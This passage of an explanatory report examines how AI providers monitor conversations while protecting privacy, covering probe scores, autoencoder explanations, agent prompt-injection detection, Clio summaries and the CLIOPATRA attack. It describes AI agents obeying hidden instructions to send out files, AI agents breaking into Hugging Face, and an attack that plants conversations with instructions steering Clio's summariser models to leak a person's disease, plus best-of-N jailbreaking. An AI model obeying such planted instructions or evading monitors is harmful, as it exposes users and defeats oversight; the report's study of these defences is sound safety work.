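A provider could store the average score of each block of tokens, a middle option between storing 2,000 token scores and storing one score for the conversation. It could then set off an alarm if any block's average passes the threshold.

To choose a block size, the provider needs to know how it affects both leakage and detection on the same records. Bell measured privacy and usefulness on the same noisy hidden states, but defined usefulness as predicting the next token. In their comparisons, McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues measured detection but did not try to rebuild text. For probe scores, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate. The table uses the 20-token passage and the stray token from the first example, with 8 bits per stored score.

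| What the provider stores | Maximum information in bits | Highest score, harmful passage | Highest score, stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token score | 16,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean of every 10 tokens | 1,600 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Mean of every 100 tokens | 160 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.059 |
| Mean of the conversation | 8 | 0.059 | 0.050 |

Ten-token blocks reduce the information by 90% and still separate the two conversations clearly. Any passage of at least 19 tokens fills at least one ten-token block, wherever it begins. With 100-token blocks, a 20-token passage fills at most a fifth of a block, so an alarm set at 0.5 would miss it.

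Block averages can be calculated from the token scores, so the full record contains at least as much evidence as the averages. But if the provider already knows which harm it is looking for and roughly how long a harmful passage lasts, it gains little by keeping the individual scores. Real scores vary more than the ones in these experiments, so the provider would have to test the block size on its own traffic. Block scores from a probe for illness could still reveal the technician's chemotherapy and roughly where he mentioned it.

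Providers can also use detailed scores to stop a chatbot's reply partway through, which they can't do with a score computed at the end. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety model that makes this possible by scoring each token as the chatbot writes it. The Qwen Team reports that this model is only modestly less accurate than the team's version that reads the complete text. The provider can delete the token scores once the reply ends.

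### Choosing which tokens to explain

An auditor can't tell from a score why a passage looked harmful. A natural-language autoencoder turns a hidden state into a short paragraph that a person can read. Its first model writes the paragraph, and its second tries to rebuild the hidden state from it. Training favours paragraphs that let the second model do this accurately.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *SELECTING THE MOST INFORMATIVE TOKENS IN NATURAL LANGUAGE AUTOENCODERS*, asked how many of these explanations an auditor needs. They generated about 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The others contained lies or concealed words. A separate language model judged whether each explanation described the relevant threat.

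In three of the collections, 1.3% to 30% of the explanations did so, depending on the model and collection. In one collection of prompt injections, explanations for tokens inside the attack mentioned it 13 to 66 times as often as those for tokens outside.

The researchers compared 13 signals that might show which tokens to explain, such as how surprising a token was or how much the hidden state had changed. These signals usually did worse than a simple method based on the structure of the chat, which chose tokens by their position and by whether they belonged to the system's instructions, a user's message, the reply or the formatting between them. On three of the four datasets, explaining only 5% of tokens produced an explanation that described the threat 95.8% as often as explaining all of them.

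This method benefits from each dataset placing its threats in a fixed part of the conversation. It also had to learn from explanations the judge had already labelled. The technician's request could appear anywhere in his messages, so the 5% figure may not carry over to ordinary chats.

Evenly spaced tokens give a rough estimate of how many an auditor needs to check without such clues. Eight positions in 2,000 tokens are 250 tokens apart, so the chance that one lands in a randomly placed 40-token passage is only 16%. With a hundred positions, or 5% of the tokens, two always land in the passage, although the explanations there might not mention the request.

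Reading fewer positions doesn't necessarily protect privacy. The explanations averaged 130 tokens each, so explaining 100 positions in the technician's conversation would produce about 13,000 tokens, more than six times the length of the conversation. Because training favours explanations that preserve the hidden state, an explanation of the harmful passage might also mention the technician's illness. An auditor who reads the explanations should therefore expect to see private content, even without seeing the transcript.

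The same openness can be valuable for auditing a model. Torrielli and colleagues used 12 models that other training had taught to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The explanations named the correct word at 14% to 27% of positions. Where the text was identical for all three words, they named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

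The prompts didn't contain the secret words, so the information must have come from changes that training made to the models. Gao's argument that hidden states contain no information beyond the text assumes a fixed model. Hidden states can therefore still reveal something about the model that the conversation doesn't show.

The explanations can also be false. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) notes that the developers of these autoencoders warn about invented claims, and it treats the explanations as noisy evidence.

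### Whether an agent obeyed an attack

Suppose the technician's assistant, which can run commands at the clinic, reads an email containing a hidden instruction to send out the clinic's files. An alarm that goes off at that point has detected an attack, but the auditor also needs to know whether the assistant obeyed.

Sinha tested whether probes can tell the difference. The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools such as email and encounter hidden instructions. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, took an unsafe action in 141 of 240 attacked cases and stayed safe in the other 99. Another 40 cases contained no attack.

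Sinha first trained a probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. It distinguished attacked but safe cases from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC was only 0.629 for picking out the attacked cases in which the model acted unsafely. The probe had mostly learned to recognise attacks, which helped during training because some of the safe cases contained no attack.

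Sinha then trained probes on attacked cases only, using hidden states from before the action. The best probe predicted unsafe actions with an AUROC of 0.853. A detector that used word frequencies in the visible text did equally well, at 0.855. When no user task appeared in both training and testing, the averages fell to 0.795 for the probe and 0.780 for the text detector. Hidden states therefore gave little or no advantage over the text in predicting unsafe actions among attacked cases.

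The first kind of training gave different results on other models. On Mistral-7B, the probe learned to predict unsafe actions but ranked attacked and clean cases in the wrong order. On OLMo-2-7B, it learned both distinctions. A provider that publishes a weekly count of "unsafe agent sessions" therefore needs to test what its probe responds to. With the first Qwen probe, the count could double because attackers sent twice as many emails, even if the agents obeyed no more of them than before.

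A pooled score can also hide when the evidence appeared. One of Sinha's detectors took explanations of the hidden states at each step and combined them for the whole case. It identified unsafe cases with an AUROC of 0.934 when it could use the step containing the action, but only 0.556 when limited to earlier steps. The detector would therefore be useful for investigating an action afterwards, but would do little better than guessing as an alarm meant to prevent it.

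To train a probe on the right distinction, an auditor needs examples of agents that obeyed, and these may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of balancing the two groups, raised the area under the curve by about 0.05 on average. This would help an auditor who has just found the first few cases, but only if the provider still has the hidden states or the text needed to recompute them.

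### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A detector that ranks cases well can still miss unsafe ones when false alarms must be rare. Gao ran each AgentDojo case ten times and used a probe to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instruction. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, counting a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt at it scored above the threshold. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

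AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one. A few safe attempts with very high scores can push that threshold above the scores of every unsafe attempt, even if most unsafe attempts score higher than most safe ones. Taking the highest score from up to ten safe attempts makes this more likely.

Gao had planned on at least 40 positive cases and therefore considers the result insufficiently supported. Still, if the 38 cases are independent, detecting none of them makes a true detection rate above about 8% unlikely. With two other monitors, thresholds intended to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

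The alarms worked better on single texts. On the high-stakes texts from McKenzie and colleagues, a detector that combined hidden states with the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of positives at the 5% setting. On a test of whether a model would refuse a request, the figures were 0.935 and 72%.

A provider needs a minimum number of harmless cases to set a reliable threshold. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The probability that the false-positive rate, the share of future harmless cases above the threshold, will be more than α is (1 − α)^*m*. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 5%, the provider needs 59 cases. For a rate below 10%, it needs 29. On another agent benchmark, Gao had only 23, so the method set no threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.874.

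Someone has to establish that the cases are harmless, which will often mean reading them, and this intrudes on privacy before monitoring begins. Test accounts or volunteers could supply some cases, but a threshold set using them may not hold for real customers whose conversations look different.

### Order and permission

Shuffling the token scores doesn't change their mean, maximum or softmax-weighted average. A rolling mean shows only that several high scores occurred close together. An individual score can still reflect earlier tokens, but only if the provider trains the probe to use them.

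Permission, such as the clinic's consent to a test of its defences, is especially hard to capture in a score. The compliance test by Sadhu and colleagues involved a similar problem, because a detector had to combine a rule with a description of what someone did.

Deleting the rule and retraining the probe barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.952 to 0.955. Replacing the rule with one from an unrelated area made no difference either, so the probe had been using only the description.

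They then built a test in which neither the rule nor the company's conduct was enough on its own to show whether the company had complied. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, while another requires it to keep the data for at least 90 days. A company that deletes data after 400 days breaks the first rule and follows the second, and one that deletes it after 30 days does the opposite. The test contained 200 such groups of four rule-and-conduct pairs, covering eight areas of regulation.

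| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probes | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe trained on this test | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Safety model that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language model answering immediately | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Guessing would get all four answers right in 6.25% of groups. Step-by-step reasoning did far better, although Sadhu and colleagues tried it on only 40 groups and gave it more computing time than the other methods.

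In a separate test, a safety model given the rules identified the relevant one 91% to 95% of the time. When the researchers replaced that rule with one that permitted the action, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Finding the technician's signed agreement would similarly be of little use if it didn't affect the detector's verdict.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* handles some of these cases with a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context. A provider could use such a label to send the technician's request for review instead of treating it as an attack. The reviewer would still need the earlier messages, and perhaps evidence from outside the conversation, to decide whether the technician had permission.

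### Evidence across conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested multi-turn attacks that each took place within a single conversation, and even then the selected probe missed about a quarter of them. If a harmful task extends over several conversations and the provider judges each one separately, every score may stay below the threshold, leaving the count of flagged conversations at zero.

An auditor who can link scores from the same user can combine weak evidence from several conversations. Suppose each of five conversations is three times as likely to come from an offender as from an innocent user. If the evidence is independent, the five together are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to come from an offender. In a population with 40 offenders among a million users, this raises the probability that the user is an offender from 0.004% to about 1%. That could justify a closer look, but not an accusation,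 since about 99 in 100 such users would be innocent.

The provider can do this calculation without storing token scores, but it needs a numerical score for each conversation and a way to link conversations to an account. A yes-or-no flag discards evidence below the threshold, and a weekly total for all users removes the link to individual accounts. But linked scores give staff, thieves and courts a history of each user. Repeated conversations about the same legitimate job are not independent evidence, so pooling their scores could make a careful contractor look increasingly suspicious.

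A linked history of scores may show a pattern but not its purpose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to address purpose directly in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they had unredacted transcripts to work from. The AI evaluation organisation METR published their investigation in August 2026.

Counts alone would probably not have been enough to show why the agents broke in, because a count is the same whether they were following an instruction, trying to do well on a task or pursuing some other goal. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs to know what the agents had read, what they wrote before acting and what they did with the access they gained. An investigator with this much detail about the technician's sessions could look for the clinic's consent, but would also see the technician's remark about chemotherapy.

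## Tests of aggregated conversation summaries

Written summaries of many similar conversations could give an auditor more detail than a weekly count but less than a full transcript. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to produce such summaries from millions of conversations with Claude. Analysts normally see a description of each group of conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

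### From a conversation to a cluster summary

Clio starts from an analyst's question, such as what the user asked the assistant to do. A small language model, instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details, reads each conversation and answers the question in a sentence or two. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. (Clio computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.) The technician's facet might be "write a script that makes nightly backups and encrypts an organisation's files". His remark about chemotherapy would probably disappear at this step because it is unrelated to his request.

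An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, and Clio groups similar vectors using k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, which can be in the thousands for a large run. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters barely change.

Clio next discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the answers, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence summary, again under instructions to leave out private information.

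In Clio's last privacy step, a model rates each summary from 1 to 5. A 1 means the summary could identify a person or a small group, and a 2 means it could identify an organisation or community. Clio removes summaries with either rating. Analysts can browse the rest as a map or as a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones.

A run on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, so a provider can process far more conversations this way than its staff could read. None of the steps mathematically guarantees privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy difficult to apply to rich text descriptions, so they use several imperfect layers of protection and test the result.

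### Accuracy on known topics

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 topics, such as financial planning and theology. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

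Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations, which covered 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs. The drop was probably due partly to overlap between some of the topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which may also have made the test conversations worse.

Both sets had about 1,000 conversations per topic on average, so the test doesn't show how well Clio measures rare topics. Suppose a harmful topic accounts for 1,000 of a million conversations, and Clio assigns 94% of conversations on every topic correctly. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the other 19 topics, the harmful category would contain about 940 conversations that belong there and more than 3,000 that don't. Real mistakes would mostly be between similar topics, so a harmful category that resembles a popular harmless one could be even less reliable.

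Human reviewers also compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model sometimes omitted requests. It usually kept the most harmful ones, which would help an auditor looking for the technician's 40 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the published accuracy figures apply only to facets about topics, not to those that judge how the model behaved or how the user felt. Those judgments are closer to what an auditor needs to know about intent.

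### Anthropic's privacy test

For the privacy test, Tamkin and colleagues took 5,000 real conversations and had a model rate the text at each stage on the scale from 1 to 5. About 10% of the raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, which meant they contained private information. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The number of summaries matters more here than the number of conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, the test covered about 50 summaries. Finding no private information in 50 summaries is consistent with almost 6% of all such summaries containing some.

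The result also depends on what the rating model counts as private. The model was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had created the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless summaries. The scale measures whether a text identifies someone, not whether it is sensitive. One example in the model's instructions gives the top score for privacy to a summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing in it points to a particular person. A reader who already knows something about the user may be able to identify them from much less information.

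Clio's first layer relies on a language model to notice names and leave them out. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests this ability on short passages and finds that models often overlook names that could be taken for something else. For example, a model might miss the name Rose Field but catch Margaret Johnson. The paper doesn't test Clio as a whole, whose cluster summary and final check could still remove a name that the first layer missed.

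*CanaryBench* (2026) tests the final output instead, by planting made-up identifiers in synthetic conversations and searching the cluster summaries for them. A match proves a leak without anyone having to judge what counts as private. But this method can't detect a paraphrase, and it gives little evidence of how often real users' details would leak, because the testers choose what to plant and where.

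### What safety staff see

Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The privacy test therefore doesn't cover the runs that matter most to a safety auditor. Without a minimum size, a cluster can consist of one person's conversation, and the 1.5% rate for single summaries is then a better guide to the privacy risk than the zero rate for cluster summaries.

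Staff can use aggregated summaries to find abuse that they would miss in separate conversations. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. A shop owner might ask for such keywords as readily as a spammer, so one request is almost no evidence of intent, but the same request from many accounts suggests coordination. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

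Clio also found many accounts that used an identical, complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some groups varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still linked them because it compares meaning. In each case, the summaries led investigators to examine the accounts to find out what was going on.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it didn't know what kinds of misuse to expect. It ran the system on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, after launching that ability in October 2024, and on conversations about politics before the US elections that year. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules forbid.

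Aggregated summaries can also be used to check other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the cluster titles often showed why. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs, statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and programming questions related to security. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A careful contractor could benefit from this check, since his questions about encryption look much like the wrongly flagged programming questions.

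The technician would probably escape notice if he acted alone. Unless the analyst asks for a very large number of clusters, k-means will put his conversation in the nearest large cluster, perhaps one on backup scripts, and the summary will describe what most users in that cluster wanted. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't establish what a user intends or prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

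### An attack with planted conversations

A minimum cluster size protects a user only if the other conversations in the cluster are real. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents an attack that groups one user's conversation with fake ones.

The attacker in these tests wants to learn which disease a particular person has. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of 47 possible diseases, and knows the minimum cluster size, which was 50 in the main tests. The attacker can also read the published summaries, open accounts and submit conversations.

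Each planted conversation mentions the known age, gender and symptom so that it resembles the target's conversation. It also contains hidden instructions for two of Clio's models. One set tells the conversation summariser to preserve the planted text, and the other tells the cluster summariser to include any medical history it finds.

The attacker plants 49 copies, one short of Clio's minimum cluster size of 50. Clio discards the cluster unless the target's conversation joins it, in which case Clio publishes a summary that may name the disease. The minimum therefore helps the attacker, because the cluster appears only when it includes someone else's conversation.

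Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants. They added 100 synthetic medical conversations as targets, one at a time, and ran the copy with four families of models. The attacker searched the summaries for the known details and a disease, and made an educated guess if the search failed. The last column shows how often the search succeeded.

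| Models running the copy | Target joined the planted cluster | Right disease, text search or guess | Right disease, language model reading the summaries | Disease found without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% | 17% |

Without summaries, an educated guess was right 22% of the time. The abstract's figure of up to 65% matches the result for Qwen in the last column. The comparable figure for the Claude models, which are closest to the real system, is 17%. All 17 of those answers were correct, so the other 17 of the attacker's 34 successes came from guessing.

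The attack works because the first summary often keeps details that identify the target. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote these summaries, 53% included the target's gender, 22% the age, 27% the symptoms and 49% the disease.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested the method on non-medical conversations, using 100 requests to build an app that each contained a company name and a secret access key. The attacker, who knew the type of app and the company, recovered 56 of the keys. The requests told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to remain in the first summary.

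### How realistic the attack is

The attack becomes much harder as the number of conversations grows, because the target's conversation could be in any of a larger number of clusters. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack found the disease without guessing for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The claim of perfect precision at 100,000 conversations is based on only two answers, from 100 targets. Anthropic's published analysis of general use covered a million conversations.

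Annamalai and colleagues argue that a system fails to protect privacy if it clearly exposes even a few people. That is a reasonable standard for a system that promises privacy to everyone. Failing it doesn't mean that an attacker could choose any user and expect to succeed.

Random sampling is another obstacle. If Clio processes one in a hundred conversations, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 copies to get an average of 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included. The attacker can plant extra copies to be sure of reaching the minimum, but then the cluster appears whether or not the target is in it. In the tests with Claude, 9% of targets still joined the planted copies when there were 1,000 in the sample. But the model that writes the summary reads only 50 of the answers, so the target's answer would be among them about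 5% of the time. Combining the two rates, the model would read the answer of roughly one target in 220.

The targets were also unusually easy to find. Each was a conversation about a medical problem that stated the person's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. The technician, by contrast, mentioned his illness only in passing in a conversation about backups. Someone who wanted to confirm it would need to guess that he had mentioned it to an assistant while asking about something else, and the summary of his request would have to include the remark.

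Clio's built-in privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, even when the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking. Annamalai and colleagues tested the check separately because their main experiments left it out. More than half of the summaries received the top privacy score. The stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places, and that age, gender and common symptoms are generic. That is true of each detail alone, but an attacker who already knows most of them can use the combination to recognise the target.

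A human reviewer might notice a summary that describes one patient, so the researchers made a disguised version of the attack. Its summaries appear to describe requests for a paper on the link between Covid-19 and a disease, which is the one the target has. With the Claude models, about 15% of these summaries still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms. The disguised attack found the disease for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version in the same test.

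Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publication. The company commented on its feasibility, acknowledged the general risk, and described measures it was exploring, such as better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access. Anthropic has since published a threat model, which lists the harms and attackers that its releases have to withstand. The privacy harms include learning that an identifiable person has a serious medical condition, so Anthropic and the researchers agree that a successful attack would matter.

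They disagree about planted conversations, which Anthropic considers possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider wouldn't know the researcher's question or when to submit the conversations, because the company publishes the sampling period only after a study. The planted text would also have to be selected in random sampling, meet the minimum cluster size, and pass automated and human review.

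Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have both the information and a motive. Anthropic considers that a malicious researcher might design a harmful study, but not that the same person might also plant conversations. The objection seems fair, although getting the target into the sample would still be difficult. Testing the attack on the real system, with consenting volunteers as targets, would settle more than further argument about who might attempt it.

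### Adding noise to the summaries

Liu and colleagues designed *URANIA* to replace Clio's rules of thumb with differential privacy. Like Clio, the system groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when it computes the cluster centres. It extracts a few keywords from each conversation and allows a keyword only if a noisy count of the conversations containing it is high enough. It then counts the allowed keywords in each cluster, adds noise to those counts, and gives the most common keywords to a language model, which writes the summary without access to the conversations.

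This design limits what hidden instructions can do, because they can reach the model that writes the summary only as keywords. Planting 49 fake conversations around a real one doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy already assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data.

The noise affects rare topics most. Suppose the system uses ε = 1 to choose the permitted keywords, with δ at one in 100,000, and adds Laplace noise to the number of conversations that contain each keyword. If each conversation contributes one keyword, the system has to require a noisy count above about 12 to almost always hide a keyword that appears in only one conversation. If each conversation contributes five, the five keywords have to share the privacy budget, and the threshold rises to about 63.

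| Conversations with the keyword | Chance that it may appear, one keyword per conversation | Chance that it may appear, five keywords per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.0004% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 0.009% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.97% |

If 40 of a million users each ask about ransomware once, the five-keyword version would almost certainly hide the word. Even a permitted keyword might not reach the summary, because it also has to be among the most common in its cluster. A real system has less than ε = 1 available for this step, since the clustering and the later counts also use some of the privacy budget.

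Clio's minimum group size also hides small groups, but a provider can switch it off for a safety run and keep the other privacy layers. Switching off the noise in *URANIA* removes its privacy guarantee. An auditor could use the noisy version to track large changes in how people use a model, but would need another source to find a dangerous new use while only a few people have discovered it.

Liu and colleagues compared *URANIA* with a simplified version of Clio that has no formal guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues report that Liu's team found *URANIA* substantially less useful on several measures, including how many topics it covered, even with a weak privacy setting. Liu's team also tried to detect from the output whether a particular conversation was in the data. This attack mostly failed even against the simplified Clio, so it couldn't show how much protection the noise had added.

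The planted conversations are a tougher test. Annamalai and colleagues used them to attack *URANIA* with the list of diseases as its keywords, which makes the attacker's task easier. The table shows how often the attacker was right when the summary named a disease.

| System | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *URANIA*, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
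| *URANIA*, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |

The noise can make a summary name a disease that nobody in the cluster has, so the attacker can no longer trust the summary. At ε = 25, the noise worked much better than Clio's privacy check. But the mathematical guarantee at that value is extremely weak, because it allows one conversation to make an output about 72 billion times as likely. The experiment therefore shows that the noise disrupted this particular attack, but a better attack might do more damage.

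### Outside researchers who received only summaries

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as probably the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The groups wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in a sample from April and May. The groups received cluster summaries and counts but never saw the conversations.

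| Group | Subject | Sample | Clusters removed or redacted | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How people divide work between themselves and Claude | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How people feel while using Claude, and how this relates to its behaviour | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
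| METR | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The samples contained no data from business customers, and the coding sample came only from people who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models. If the clinic had a business account, the samples could not have included any of the technician's conversations.

Each group began with a proposal and revised it with Anthropic's technical help. It then tried its questions on WildChat, where it could compare the answers with the conversations themselves. The groups had a last chance to make changes before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic ran the study, and its staff read every cluster summary before releasing the results. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect users'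 privacy or its own confidential information, to keep the research accurate, or to withhold material that might help people break its rules. Otherwise the groups were free to publish what they found.

The Stanford group reported that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Early results from Oxford suggested that people were more positive when Claude was warm and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed.

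METR compared the time spent on tasks with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. To check the estimates, METR tested Claude on tasks from an earlier study in which developers' actual times were known, and found that the estimates correlated with those times. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a consistent error. If Claude estimated twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the measured saving would be far too large.

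### What the researchers could not check

Bad wording in a question can result in misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Testing the questions on WildChat helped only partly, because its users write more casually and creatively than Claude's. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made the categories misleading.

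Summaries of harmful behaviour need particular caution. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The instructions for writing cluster summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being described as "uncredentialed legal advice". A summary could similarly describe a careful contractor's request as "create ransomware", and its reader would have no way to correct it.

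Cluster size is also a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic can be split across several clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure frequency with fixed categories and use the written summaries only to understand what those categories contain.

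However, fixed categories can reveal more about individuals. Suppose a cluster has 100 conversations, and the results show that 70% of the users had low frustration and 29% had medium. Even if Anthropic suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it leads to an identifiable person or organisation.

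Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified none, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This should hide less common software, but an attacker who plants conversations could get past the higher minimum by planting more.

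Annamalai and colleagues object that the Imperial test couldn't address their attack. The testers received finished results, so they could not submit conversations beforehand. Their failure to identify anyone is good evidence about what an ordinary reader could learn from this release, but little evidence about what someone who had submitted conversations beforehand could learn.

A further drawback of giving safety auditors only summaries is that the company under audit controls almost every step. It draws the sample, runs the model that answers the questions, and decides which clusters to withhold. In the pilot, Anthropic redacted descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards, though not of what they had tried to do. This was sensible before public release, but an auditor checking whether the safeguards work would need those descriptions. Claude also writes the summaries, which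 is a weakness if the audit is meant to test whether Claude conceals its own failures.

An auditor could check some of these steps without reading anyone's conversations. For example, the auditor could secretly submit harmless test conversations about an invented project from many accounts, and see whether the results contain a cluster of about the right size with an accurate description. If the company sampled one in a hundred conversations, the auditor would have to submit about 30,000 for 300 to enter the sample. This test, which uses the attackers' method, would check whether the results were genuine and accurate, but not whether they described real users fairly. To check that, an independent reviewer would have to compare a random selection of conversations with their summaries. If 59 conversations all matched, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the summaries were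 wrong, after reading 59 conversations instead of 250,000.

Anthropic gives some outsiders access to more than summaries. It is giving a team from METR what it calls "employee-like access" for safety evaluations of its systems.

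## Systems that read everything and release only an alert

A provider can also use the detail of a transcript without showing it to anyone, by having software read the full text where no person can look and release only a short result. In the technician's case, the software would read all 2,000 tokens, including the remark about chemotherapy, and release something like "cyber misuse, high severity". OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such systems for business customers in 2026, after a dispute about whether they needed to store those customers' conversations.

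### Why Anthropic began storing conversations

Until June 9, 2026, businesses could use Anthropic's most capable models under zero data retention. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has stored prompts and outputs for 30 days if they involve Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or a later model that it considers similarly capable. The change did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

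Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. A provider could detect this attack without storing any text by counting how many requests from each account its classifiers block. But a count would miss a campaign whose requests all look harmless individually. Axios reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

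The two companies agreed about the problem. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it expected storing data to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but has not shown that the period must be 30 days.

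By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If the automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The technician's conversation, including the remark about chemotherapy, could therefore be one of the few that a person reads and that Anthropic keeps for longer.

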